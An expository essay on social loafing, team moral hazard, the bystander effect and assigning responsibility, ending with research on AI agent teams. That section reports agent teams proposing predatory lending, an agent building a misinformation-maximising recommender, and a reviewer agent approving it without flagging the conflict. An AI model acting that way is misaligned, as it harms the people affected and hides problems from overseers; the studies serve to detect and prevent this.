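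Psychologists measure social loafing as the gap between how hard people work alone and how hard they work in a group. That gap is just as small when people slack in both conditions, as the shouters who thought nobody could ever identify them did, as when they work hard in both. A small gap therefore doesn't show that people work well when nobody can check on them. An employer could eliminate the gap by no longer checking solo work, and might only get less work from everyone.

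The studies in the table also differed in other ways, such as their tasks and subjects, so the table alone can't prove that evaluation caused the differences. The microphone experiments make that explanation much more credible, because in them the same people did the same task with and without traceable output.

Karau and Williams also found that loafing shrank or disappeared under conditions unrelated to tracing anyone's work: when the task was meaningful to people, when the group was cohesive, and when their own input was unique. People also loafed less in field studies than in laboratories. Laboratory groups usually consist of strangers doing a dull task for an hour, so the average of 0.44 probably overstates how much people loaf with colleagues they know on work they care about. Ingham and colleagues had already wondered whether established rowing crews would loaf less than their groups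 of students. Czyż and colleagues (2016) later reported that taking part in team sports can eliminate loafing.

An experiment by Harkins and Petty (1982), which Shepperd describes, illustrates the effect of unique contributions. Subjects watched for signals on a television screen divided into quarters. Some believed that three other people were watching the same quarter, and others believed that each person was watching a different one. Accuracy suffered only among subjects who believed both that others were watching the same quarter and that nobody could trace their errors to them. Those who thought they were the only one watching their quarter made few errors, even when they believed the errors were untraceable.

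People reported little loafing when researchers asked how hard they had tried. Either they had not noticed that they were doing less or they did not want to admit it. Latané and colleagues cite an exception, an experiment in which people evaluating poems and editorials said they had made less effort when they were among other unidentifiable evaluators. But a group generally cannot rely on asking its members whether they are loafing, which strengthens the case for recording what each person did. Because people may not notice that they are doing less, an accusation of laziness may also surprise them.

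Karau and Williams explained all these results with their Collective Effort Model, in which a person works hard in a group if she expects her effort to improve her own performance, her performance to improve the group's result, and that result to bring her something she values, such as money, pride, other people's respect or the success of a cause. If any of these expectations fails, she has less reason to try. For example, an author who is sure that nobody will read a joint report has less reason to check her section carefully, even if she knows that checking would improve it.

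Making a member's work visible gives her a reason to work hard that does not depend on the group's result, because colleagues can praise or blame her for her own section whatever happens to the report. Doing work that no one else is doing strengthens the link between her performance and the result, while a meaningful task or a cohesive group makes the result more valuable to her. The model therefore keeps what Latané and colleagues said about visibility but treats visibility as one of several ways to motivate people. Later research has found conditions in which people work harder in a group than alone. One likely cause is the belief that the group cannot do without them.

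AI could encourage loafing in human teams, because members can hand work to it and post the result under their own names. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) observed 28 people in seven groups who brainstormed and evaluated ideas with help from a chatbot. Some left the effort to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing, though an experiment with seven groups could easily miss a moderate effect.

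### Contributions that nobody can compare

Putting a name on a piece of work helps only if someone can judge whether the work is good. Harkins and Jackson (1985) tested this by asking people to think of as many uses for an object as they could. According to Shepperd, they told some people that the experimenters would see how many uses each person had produced, and others that everyone's ideas would go into a common pool. Everyone's object was a knife, but they also told half of the people that everyone had the same object and the other half that each person had a different one.

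When people listed uses for an object, those whose output was identifiable worked harder than those whose ideas were pooled anonymously, but only if they thought everyone had the same object. If one person lists twelve uses for a knife and another lists nine for some unknown object, nobody can tell who tried harder. Identifiability had worked in the shouting experiments partly because loudness is easy to compare.

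Six people writing a joint report may be in a similar position. If each covers a different subject, the document's history can show who wrote which pages, but not whether anyone did too little. Dividing the work this way makes each writer harder to replace, which should reduce loafing, but it also makes their contributions harder to compare. A group of specialists may therefore need a record of contributions less than a group whose members all do the same job, and may also find such a record harder to use.

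People sometimes work harder when they can compare themselves with a standard, even if nobody else can see what they contributed. Szymanski and Harkins (1987) gave people a similar brainstorming task and told some of them that they would learn the average number of uses produced by the previous term's students, so they could judge their own performance. These people produced more ideas even when they believed that the experimenter could not tell who had produced what. A group might therefore reduce loafing by publishing a typical figure and letting members compare themselves with it in private. This would be less intrusive than surveillance, which can itself do damage, but it relies on members caring how they compare. Those who hold back because it benefits them may not care.

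### Visible but unnecessary

Someone may also hold back, even when others can see what she contributes, if the group does not need her work. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, studied this with tasks that combined members' efforts in different ways. In a disjunctive task, the group's score is that of its best member, as when six people look for a lost key and only one needs to find it. In a conjunctive task, the score is that of the worst member, as when hikers who must stay together walk at the pace of the slowest. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, everyone's efforts count towards the total.

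In the first of their three experiments, Kerr and Bruun had 189 students blow air in groups of two, four or eight, after leading them to believe that they were better or worse at it than others. Students who thought they were good at it tried harder when only the best score counted, and those who thought they were bad at it tried harder when only the worst score counted. Both slackened when someone of the other kind was likely to determine the result. Group size made no difference, which Kerr and Bruun blamed on a flaw in their procedure. After correcting it, they found in a further experiment with 73 students that effort fell as groups grew, whether the best or the worst score counted.

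The experimenters could identify every member's output at every group size, so anonymity cannot explain the decline. Visibility solves the problem of members getting too little credit for useful work, but it does much less when a member's work will probably make no difference. If six authors look for the same error and only one needs to find it, recording who searched most carefully will not make five of the searches any more useful.

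A group could still reward each author for the care she took, but it would then be rewarding effort that added little to the result. Giving each author different pages to check might work better. The distinction also matters when a group judges someone's record, because a low contribution may come from someone living off the others' work or from someone who has correctly seen that the group has too many people on one job. Kerr and Bruun's third experiment, with 108 students, examined how members learn from performance feedback that they are dispensable, which encourages free-riding. A weak contributor whose scores are visible to the group can also learn from them that nobody is relying on her.

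### Cashiers who can see one another

Ordinary workplaces are a harder test of the visibility view than psychology laboratories, because coworkers spend months beside colleagues they know. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) used data from a large supermarket chain to study how cashiers responded when more productive colleagues joined their shift. A slow cashier leaves more customers for the others to serve, so every cashier can free-ride. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009), the study covered 394 cashiers in six stores, and the arrival of one very fast worker made the whole group 1 percent faster.

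Mas and Moretti could investigate why because the checkouts were laid out so that one cashier could be in another's view without seeing her. They found that a cashier worked faster when productive colleagues could see him, but not when he could see them and they could not see him. The Wilson Quarterly's summary wrongly has cashiers speeding up when they can see the fast worker. The direction matters because a cashier would have to see a fast colleague to copy her technique or be inspired by her example. To worry that she would think he was leaving the work to others, he would only need to know that she could see him.

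Cashiers also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with their own. This fits with social pressure as an explanation, since it is more awkward to annoy someone you will work with again tomorrow. An early draft of the study estimated that a 10 percent rise in co-workers' usual productivity made a cashier work 1.7 percent harder, and that most of the gain came from slow workers when fast ones were present. These effects are much smaller than the losses in the shouting experiments, but the studies measured different things. The shouting experiments compared people whose output could be traced with people whose output could not, whereas the supermarket's scanners recorded each cashier's work wherever she stood. Being in a productive colleague's view added to whatever effect that record already had.

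Call-centre workers behaved similarly. *How Peer Pressure Does the Manager's Dirty Work*, from Smith School of Business, reports that call handlers took 7 percent more calls when the desks on both sides of them were occupied, and worked less hard when a neighbour's shift ended. Neighbours had a stronger effect on handlers who sat far from their supervisors. The researchers concluded that peer pressure and monitoring by managers can substitute for each other. If so, a team whose members already watch one another would gain less from a manager's monitoring.

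## The case for rewarding the group's result instead of tracking individuals

Watching people work takes time, and whoever does the watching can slack too. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz built a theory of the firm on this difficulty in "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization" (1972). In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. The total weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that someone should specialise in monitoring and keep whatever remains after paying the others. This monitor loses money whenever she overlooks a shirker, so nobody needs to monitor her.

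Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proposed a remedy that does not require anyone to watch individuals. The person at the top instead runs a pay scheme under which members do not always receive everything they produce. Moral hazard is the economists' term for the temptation to slack when others cannot see it and bear part of the cost.

### Why sharing the output is not enough

Suppose a team can observe only its total output and always divides all of it among its members, in shares that may be unequal and may change with the total. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing the output can make it worthwhile for every member to work as hard as would be best for the team. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a short proof for rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, and a longer one for all other rules.

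In the short proof, x is the team's output, aᵢ is the effort of member i, vᵢ(aᵢ) is what that effort costs her, and sᵢ(x) is her pay. The team does best if each member works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it adds to output, but she does best for herself by stopping when it would cost her as much as it adds to her pay.

Best for the team: ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Best for the member: sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

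The two agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning she receives a full dollar for every extra dollar the team produces. The same must be true of all n members, so the team would have to pay out n dollars for each extra dollar of output. It has only one, so the rule can work only for a team of one.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because a team could choose a rule under which pay jumps, for example when output reaches a round number. His longer proof covers such rules too. Suppose everyone is working as hard as is best for the team, and one member slackens just enough to reduce output by a dollar. At that level of effort, slackening saves her about a dollar's worth of work, so only a pay cut of about a dollar would deter her. Since nobody knows who slackened, the team would have to cut everyone's pay by that much. Total pay for the n members would fall by about n dollars while output fell by one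 dollar, which is impossible if the members always receive exactly what they produce.

Suppose ten people each choose an effort e that adds e to the team's output and costs them e²/2. The team does best if everyone chooses an effort of 1. Each person then produces 1 at a cost of 0.5, so the team's surplus, its output minus the cost of effort, is 5. If they share the output equally, however, each receives only a tenth of what she adds, so she chooses an effort of 0.1. The team then produces 1 at a total cost of 0.05, for a surplus of 0.95. Fixed unequal shares would make the surplus smaller still. If one member received everything, she would choose an effort of 1, the others would do nothing, and the surplus would be 0.5.

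| Members | Effort of each equal sharer | Surplus with equal shares | Attainable surplus | Share attained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

Equal sharers produce 1 in total however many of them there are, because each newcomer's work only replaces effort that the others withdraw.

In a large company, a share of the result can be almost worthless as an incentive. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont announced a group bonus for its fibres division, which paid nothing if profits fell below 80 percent of a target. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchies"), a Japanese review of the debate that Holmström started, considers a marketing specialist who saves the division $10,000 on advertising. If half of that went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, she would receive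 25 cents. But the specialist, Jean Tanner, told *The Wall Street Journal* that she would now check expenses three or four times instead of twice at most. A 25-cent share can hardly explain this change, although one employee's stated plans are weak evidence.

### Making every member decisive

Holmström's remedy was to make the team forfeit its output if it misses a target. In the example, each of the ten members receives 1 if the total reaches 10, and nobody receives anything otherwise. A member who expects the others to put in 1 each can do the same and end up with 0.5 after subtracting 0.5 for her effort. If she puts in 0.99, she saves almost no effort and loses all her pay. Her best alternative is to do no work, which leaves her with 0. She therefore works fully, as do the others, and the team achieves the whole surplus of 5 without anyone checking an individual's work.

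*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) explains that the penalty works because it makes every member decisive. Kerr and Bruun's students made less effort when they thought the group's score would probably not depend on them. Under Holmström's scheme, each member's effort determines whether anyone receives anything, even in a team of a hundred.

But each member has to trust the others to work. If the other nine do nothing, the tenth would have to produce all 10 units herself, at a cost of 50, for pay of 1. So if everyone expects the others to do nothing, each member's best choice is to do nothing too. Even a small doubt can stop a member from working. She will make up for a shortfall only while her effort costs less than her pay, which limits her to an effort of about 1.41. If she expects the other nine to fall 5 percent short of their 9 units, she would have to put in 1.45, at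 a cost of 1.05, and would do better to do nothing. Unlike in the public goods game, pessimism can therefore change what even a purely selfish member does.

Members who cover a shortfall can also end up doing free-riders' work. Rasmusen (1987) mentions in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that a member who expects someone else to shirk may work harder to avoid the penalty. In the example, eight members could put in 1.25 each while two do nothing. Each of the eight keeps only 0.22 after the cost of her effort, but she would get nothing if she slackened. The two free-riders receive 1 each for no work. Because the total is exactly 10, the penalty never applies, and someone looking only at the total would think everyone had contributed. The surplus, however, is 3.75 instead of 5.

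Lower pay would prevent this. If each member received 0.6 for reaching the target, nobody would be willing to put in more than about 1.1, so nine people could not produce 10 units. But a member would then give up if she expected the other nine to fall just over 1 percent short, even through honest mistakes.

### Luck and the dislike of risk

So far the group's output has depended only on effort. Rasmusen's textbook chapter shows that free-riding returns if luck also affects output, or if members are unsure what the target is, because slacking a little then makes failure only slightly more likely instead of certain.

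Suppose luck moves the ten members' total up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Near full effort, a little more work then raises the chance of reaching the target by at most 0.4 per unit of effort. With pay of 1 at stake, the extra work is worth at most 0.4 per unit to a member but costs her 1 per unit, so she cuts back, and so do the others.

A larger penalty could restore her incentive, even if it rarely applied. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a result by James Mirrlees about a single employee whose output varies along a bell curve. The employer can get very close to the best possible outcome by imposing extremely harsh penalties, but only for extremely bad results. Someone who works hard almost never gets such results, so they are strong evidence of slacking. For the team of ten, this could mean lowering the target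 from 10 to 7. A team working at full effort would miss it about once in 740 rounds, but each member would then have to lose about 226 times her normal pay. Hardly anyone could afford that, and if a hard-working team missed the target, the penalty would ruin ten people who had done nothing wrong. Holmström calls Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic".

Information about individuals becomes useful again when luck affects the result. Under Holmström's earlier informativeness principle, an additional measure is worth using if it reveals something about a person's effort that the existing measures do not. Even a very unreliable record of one member's work can meet this condition, although a group would still have to weigh its value against the expense of collecting it. If output depends only on effort and members trust one another, the group's total output already provides all the incentive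 they need. The case for ignoring individuals is therefore strongest where luck hardly affects the result.

Rasmusen (1987) found a way for a team to motivate its members by exploiting their dislike of risk, which usually makes people harder to motivate with uncertain pay. His contracts divide the whole output among the members, so no outsider has to take what the team forfeits. If the output falls short, a lottery decides who is punished. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one member is punished and the others divide what he loses. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone is punished except one member, who takes everything.

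Suppose each of the ten has put down a deposit of 5 and output is just under 10. Under the scapegoat contract, one member loses his deposit and each of the others gains about 1.67. Under the massacre contract, nine lose their deposits and the tenth gains about 55. The average gain is about 1 under both contracts, as it is with an equal split, so neither lottery deters someone who is indifferent to risk more than an equal split would, but someone who dislikes risk enough will work to avoid the lottery. Rasmusen proved that if any contract that shares out the whole output can achieve the best result, the massacre contract can too, because its lottery is the riskiest.

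Rasmusen concedes that people may find random punishments "morally distressing". There is also a practical problem, because every member would prefer to cancel the lottery after a shortfall but before the draw. He suggests holding the draw after the work is done but before anyone knows the output. Only a shirker would then object, since hard workers would have nothing to fear. This relies on his assumption that luck doesn't affect output. If it did, hard workers would sometimes face the lottery, and their dislike of risk, which makes the lottery a deterrent, would also make it a burden on them.

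### Who keeps the forfeited output?

A team that produces 9.9 instead of the required 10 is supposed to forfeit all of it, but its members would rather cancel the agreement and share the 9.9. If they expect to do that, the penalty won't deter free-riding. Holmström's solution was to promise the forfeited output to an outsider who does none of the work and would gain by enforcing the agreement. He thought this gave firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide all the output among themselves.

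However, the outsider now profits when the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that this could undermine the scheme. If the ten members produce 10, they receive all of it and the outsider gets nothing. If they produce 9.99, he gets 9.99. He could therefore pay one member 1.1 to work slightly less and keep about 8.9. The bribed member gains, but the other nine have worked for nothing. If they expect this, they will not work.

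Letting the outsider keep part of the output when the team succeeds does not remove the temptation. Whatever the wage, he saves ten wages by paying a bribe slightly larger than one wage. Eswaran and Kotwal gave this as a reason firms spend so much on supervision when a group penalty would seem cheaper. Workers at Du Pont had a similar worry. Wayne Jefferson, a union representative, said many feared that management would understate the division's profits to avoid paying the bonus. He asked how they could check whether they had met the target.

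As 鵜野 recounts, Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that members who can see the output could dismiss the outsider after any shortfall. Members have no reason to slacken unless bribed, so a shortfall would prove that he had bribed one of them. This inference fails if bad luck can also cause a shortfall. The threat of dismissal also works only if the outsider has something to lose. In the basic scheme he earns nothing when the team succeeds, so he would lose little unless he were dismissed before collecting the forfeited output.

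A public authority may be a safer outsider to collect fines from the group, since its officials do not normally keep the money. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) reviews schemes that penalise or reward each polluter or resource user according to how the whole group performs. One is the ambient tax, under which each polluter pays according to the total pollution in, for example, a shared lake.

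Another solution is to let two teams act as outsiders for each other. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* describes a scheme in which the team that contributes less pays the other in proportion to the difference between them. The money stays within the two teams, and nobody needs to know what any individual gave. With the payoffs in Fehr and Gächter's game, a player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it. If the trailing team paid the leading team more than 2.4 tokens for each token of difference, and each team of four split its gains and losses equally, contributing that token would bring the player more than 0.6 extra. She would do best by contributing everything, whatever anyone else did. In a laboratory test, contributions came close to the best possible level when the experimenters set the payments appropriately. Outside the laboratory,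 members might find it easier to spoil the other team's work than to improve their own, since either would shift the difference in their favor.

### What repetition adds

Most teams work together more than once, so members can punish a bad result by working less in future, without a contract or an outsider. If members could see what everyone had done, and cared enough about the future, this threat could keep them all working. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, showed how much harder this is when members can see only the result.

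In their example, two partners run a business that either succeeds or fails in each period. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Success brings each partner 1, and an effort of a reduces his payoff by q × a². Neither sees how hard the other works. With q = 2.8, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
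| Playing once | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best outcome of repeated play | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Best for the pair | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

In the best outcome of repeated play, the partners work harder than is good for them. If each put in 0.36, the business would still fail 29 percent of the time, and neither could tell whether the other had slackened. They would have to punish themselves even for innocent failures, because otherwise a partner could slacken and blame bad luck. If each puts in 0.50 instead, the business fails only if someone slackens, and both can respond to a failure by reducing their effort to 0.18 for good. This threat keeps them working, so they never have to carry it out, but the extra effort uses up most of what they gain from cooperating. If q is 3 or more, they gain nothing from repetition.

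In the example, the ceiling of 0.30 applies even if the partners discount the future only slightly, so they cannot reach the best outcome. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proved that partners can reach it if they care as much about the distant future as about today.

Radner and colleagues explain this by comparing partners with an employer and an employee. Someone whose effort is hidden must do better than average after a good result and worse than average after a bad one. If only the employee's effort is hidden, the employer can pay the reward and collect the penalty, so together they lose nothing. If both partners' efforts are hidden, both must do better than average after the same good results. Their average must therefore stay below the best they could achieve together, or there would be nothing left to reward them with.

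Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, found the conditions under which sufficiently patient members can overcome this. The main one is that for any two members, a change in one's behaviour must not produce the same pattern of visible results as a change in the other's. This is a formal version of identifiability, but it doesn't require anyone to see what a member did, or any single result to prove who was at fault. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a blog post on the paper, describes a related condition on how a single member's different actions affect the results, since punishment based on results can't deter a member who can slacken without changing them.

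Suppose a fact-checker and a proofreader work on the same report, and each could save effort worth 1 by skipping her job. If the fact-checker skips hers, the chance that a reader complains about a wrong fact rises from 10 to 30 percent. If the proofreader skips hers, the chance of a complaint about a misprint rises by the same amount. A complaint doesn't prove that either of them skipped her job, because one arrives 10 percent of the time even after careful work. But they can agree that the fact-checker pays the proofreader 6 after a complaint about a fact, and that the proofreader pays the fact-checker 6 after a complaint about a misprint. Skipping the job would then cost either of them an extra 1.2 on average, which is more than it saves. When both do their jobs, the payments cancel out over time. In a repeated partnership without money, they could settle these debts by taking on more of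 the shared work later.

This arrangement would be impossible if readers complained only that the report was bad, because the colleagues would not know who should pay whom. They could only punish themselves together, as the partners in Radner and colleagues' model do. Measuring the result more precisely does not necessarily help. In the team of ten, output depends only on the sum of everyone's efforts and on luck, so a shortfall looks the same whoever causes it.

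Payments must also be large when members' effects on the results differ only slightly. If skipping the fact-check raised the chance of a complaint only from 10 to 11 percent, the fact-checker would have to pay more than 100 times the gain from skipping after each complaint to make skipping unprofitable. A team can make the differences larger by giving its members separate jobs, so that each kind of failure points towards one person.

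## The case for giving one member the responsibility

Each of the six authors left it to the others to call the printer. They had all finished their own chapters, so neither a log of their work nor a bonus for a good report would have given any one of them a particular reason to call. People who want groups to assign each task to one named member think many failures are like this, and that the group has to decide in advance who will act and give that person the authority to do so.

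### One witness or five

The best-known evidence comes from Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. They ran it after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Each student sat alone in a room and joined a discussion over an intercom, where all the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer and choke and asked for help. About two minutes later his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

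| Witnesses, including the student | Reported the seizure before the microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed she was the only witness eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 percent of those who believed they were one of five. Students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but had not been affected by it. Darley and Latané also compared the students' speed with 16 measures of personality and background, and only the size of the community where a student grew up was related to speed. Choosing more responsible people would therefore probably have helped the victim less than telling one student that it was her job to report the seizure.

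The victim, however, needs only one witness to act. If each of n witnesses has a probability P of reporting by a certain time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By the time the microphone cut out, this chance was 85 percent with one witness, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five, so the extra witnesses almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance. But the groups of five were slower to report. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had reported the seizure, compared with nobody in the groups of five.

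*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew one another. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment, led by Peter Fischer, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50 percent of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6 percent did if someone else was with them. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. A wrong figure in a report is less alarming than a fire, so a group of colleagues may be slower to deal with it.

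Outside the laboratory, bystanders to violence usually help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster for *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 91 percent of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four stepped in. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1, so ten more would raise an 80 percent chance of help to about 91 percent. Philpot and colleagues also note that later research has questioned the story of the 38 witnesses.

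Darley and Latané's finding could still hold, because Philpot and colleagues did not measure whether each person was less willing to help in a crowd than alone. Most of the conflicts took place near bars and shops, and even a calming gesture counted as help. People on a street can also see whether anyone has stepped in, which the students could not. But a reanalysis by Stalder (2008), which Philpot and colleagues cite, found that larger groups gave more help even when the witnesses were separated. A crowd at a fight probably doesn't need to make one person responsible for helping. The case for doing so is stronger when a task is easy to overlook, a delay does harm, or members can't tell whether someone else has already acted.

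### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) described diffusion of responsibility as a game. Each of n players can act at a cost c, and if at least one acts, all receive a benefit b that is larger than c. Suppose calling the printer takes an author 2 minutes and a correct report saves each author 10 minutes of apologies. She saves 2 minutes by not calling if someone else will, but gains 8 by calling if nobody else will. Her best choice therefore depends on what the others do, unlike in the public goods game.

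Suppose the authors cannot consult one another and all reason alike, so each holds back with the same probability q. An author who calls gets b − c for certain. An author who holds back gets b unless the other n − 1 all hold back too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. She will leave her choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to her.

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

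The chance that nobody calls is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With the figures above, c/b is 0.2.

| Authors who noticed the error | Chance that a given author calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 6 | 28% | 14% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding authors makes it more likely that nobody calls. An author is indifferent between calling and holding back only if the chance that all the others hold back is exactly 20 percent, however many others there are. In a large group, each author almost never calls, so the chance that nobody calls rises toward 20 percent.

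The six authors also waste effort. They make 1.65 calls on average, although one would be enough, and 14 percent of the time nobody calls. Each gets an average benefit of 8 minutes, the same as if she always made the call herself. If the group names one author to call, the other five each get 10 minutes and she gets 8, which is no worse than her average without the arrangement.

Giving one member the responsibility also needs no penalty. An author who knows that nobody else will call gains 8 minutes by calling, so she has enough reason to call. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game has n stable outcomes in which exactly one player acts, but that players usually can't reach any of them without coordination. Naming someone provides that coordination, while asking for volunteers may not provide enough. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) analysed a version in which members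 volunteer anonymously and only one of the volunteers has to do the job, and found that the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the size of the group.

Real groups do better than the formula predicts. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the chance that nobody had reported the seizure by the time the microphone cut out was about 15 percent whether there were one, two or five witnesses. In Philpot and colleagues' footage, larger crowds failed less often. *Let George Do It* also notes that many large groups have overcome the problem. The model is more useful for explaining why a group of willing people might fail than for predicting how often it will.

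The model also assumes that the task is worth doing for whoever does it. Checking a section of the report took its author 5 hours and saved her only 2, so assigning her the task would not make it worthwhile for her. She would still need a reward, a penalty or a sense of duty. Assigning it to her does make a penalty possible, because the others know who was responsible if the job isn't done.

### When only one member could have prevented it

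Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, asked whether a group can organise its decisions so that no outcome ever has more than one responsible member. They treat a member as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more members are responsible for the same outcome. By that definition, all six authors are responsible for the misprint, since any of them could have called.

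One example is the presidential veto in the United States. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress, if treated as a single decision-maker, could have done so by overriding the veto, so each can blame the other.

Naumov and Tao proved that a group whose members decide in turn, knowing all the earlier decisions, can avoid diffusion of responsibility only through an "elected dictatorship". However the process unfolds, it must reach a point where one member can choose any of the possible outcomes. If the group has only two members, one of them must have that power from the start.

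The main idea of the proof is that whoever makes the last real choice is responsible for the result, because she could have chosen differently. An earlier member is also responsible if he could have ruled out that result. For her to be the only one responsible, nobody before her can have been able to rule out any result. Earlier members can still influence who decides. For example, a manager could pick one of two colleagues to make a decision without becoming responsible for it in this sense, as long as either colleague would have a free choice.

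Under the theorem, the group could make one author solely responsible for the misprint only by preventing the other five from calling the printer, perhaps by giving her alone the number. It would then be clear whom to blame, but if she fell ill, nobody could correct the page. A group that wants the call made would do better to name one author to call and let the others keep the number. Responsibility would remain diffused in Naumov and Tao's sense, since any of the six could still prevent the misprint, but each would know who was expected to act.

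The theorem does not cover groups that decide simultaneously. In a secret majority vote among three or more people, no voter can guarantee a result regardless of how the others vote, so by the same definition no voter is responsible for it, alone or jointly with another. Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss this opposite problem, the responsibility gap, in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In many American states, for example, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither could have saved him alone.

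A group can create the same gap by naming an owner who needs someone else's permission to act. If the author in charge of errors may not contact the printer without the editor's approval, she can't guarantee a correct page, and neither can an editor who doesn't know about the error. Advocates of naming an owner therefore insist that the owner also have the authority to act.

Sometimes a group can make one member responsible by changing the order in which people act. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team of one woman and two men must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If all three choose their costumes separately, none can ensure a match. If the men choose first, the woman can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified for not having a match. Giving one author the final read-through of the report would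 have a similar effect, if that author could still make changes.

### AI teams in which nobody owned the result

Researchers can test the effect of naming an owner more directly with AI agents, because they can run the same job many times and change who is responsible. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting proposals based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. In each task, the agents could do better commercially by behaving less ethically.

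Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. In the consulting tasks, they judged ethics by the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, and the teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more requests, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical. In one task, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes. A team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

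The transcripts suggest that responsibility was lost partly because a manager agent divided the job, and ethical limits that it did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. Some agents with broad roles raised concerns by email, but agents with narrow tasks ignored them and then left them out of later messages. In a software task, an agent developed a way of recommending news that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes that someone else is looking after ethics.

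Several members of the same group then tested ways to prevent this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

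Nobody could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, and a budget of $1,000 pays for treating only 14 of the 28. The agents therefore had to choose between patients' safety and the budget. The researchers compared the choice a single agent made with the choice a team made. In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

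The table below shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. To create the safety lead, the manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorised that coder to change any file. The safety document was a specification for the whole system, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

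| Claude model | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +79 | +54 | +84 |
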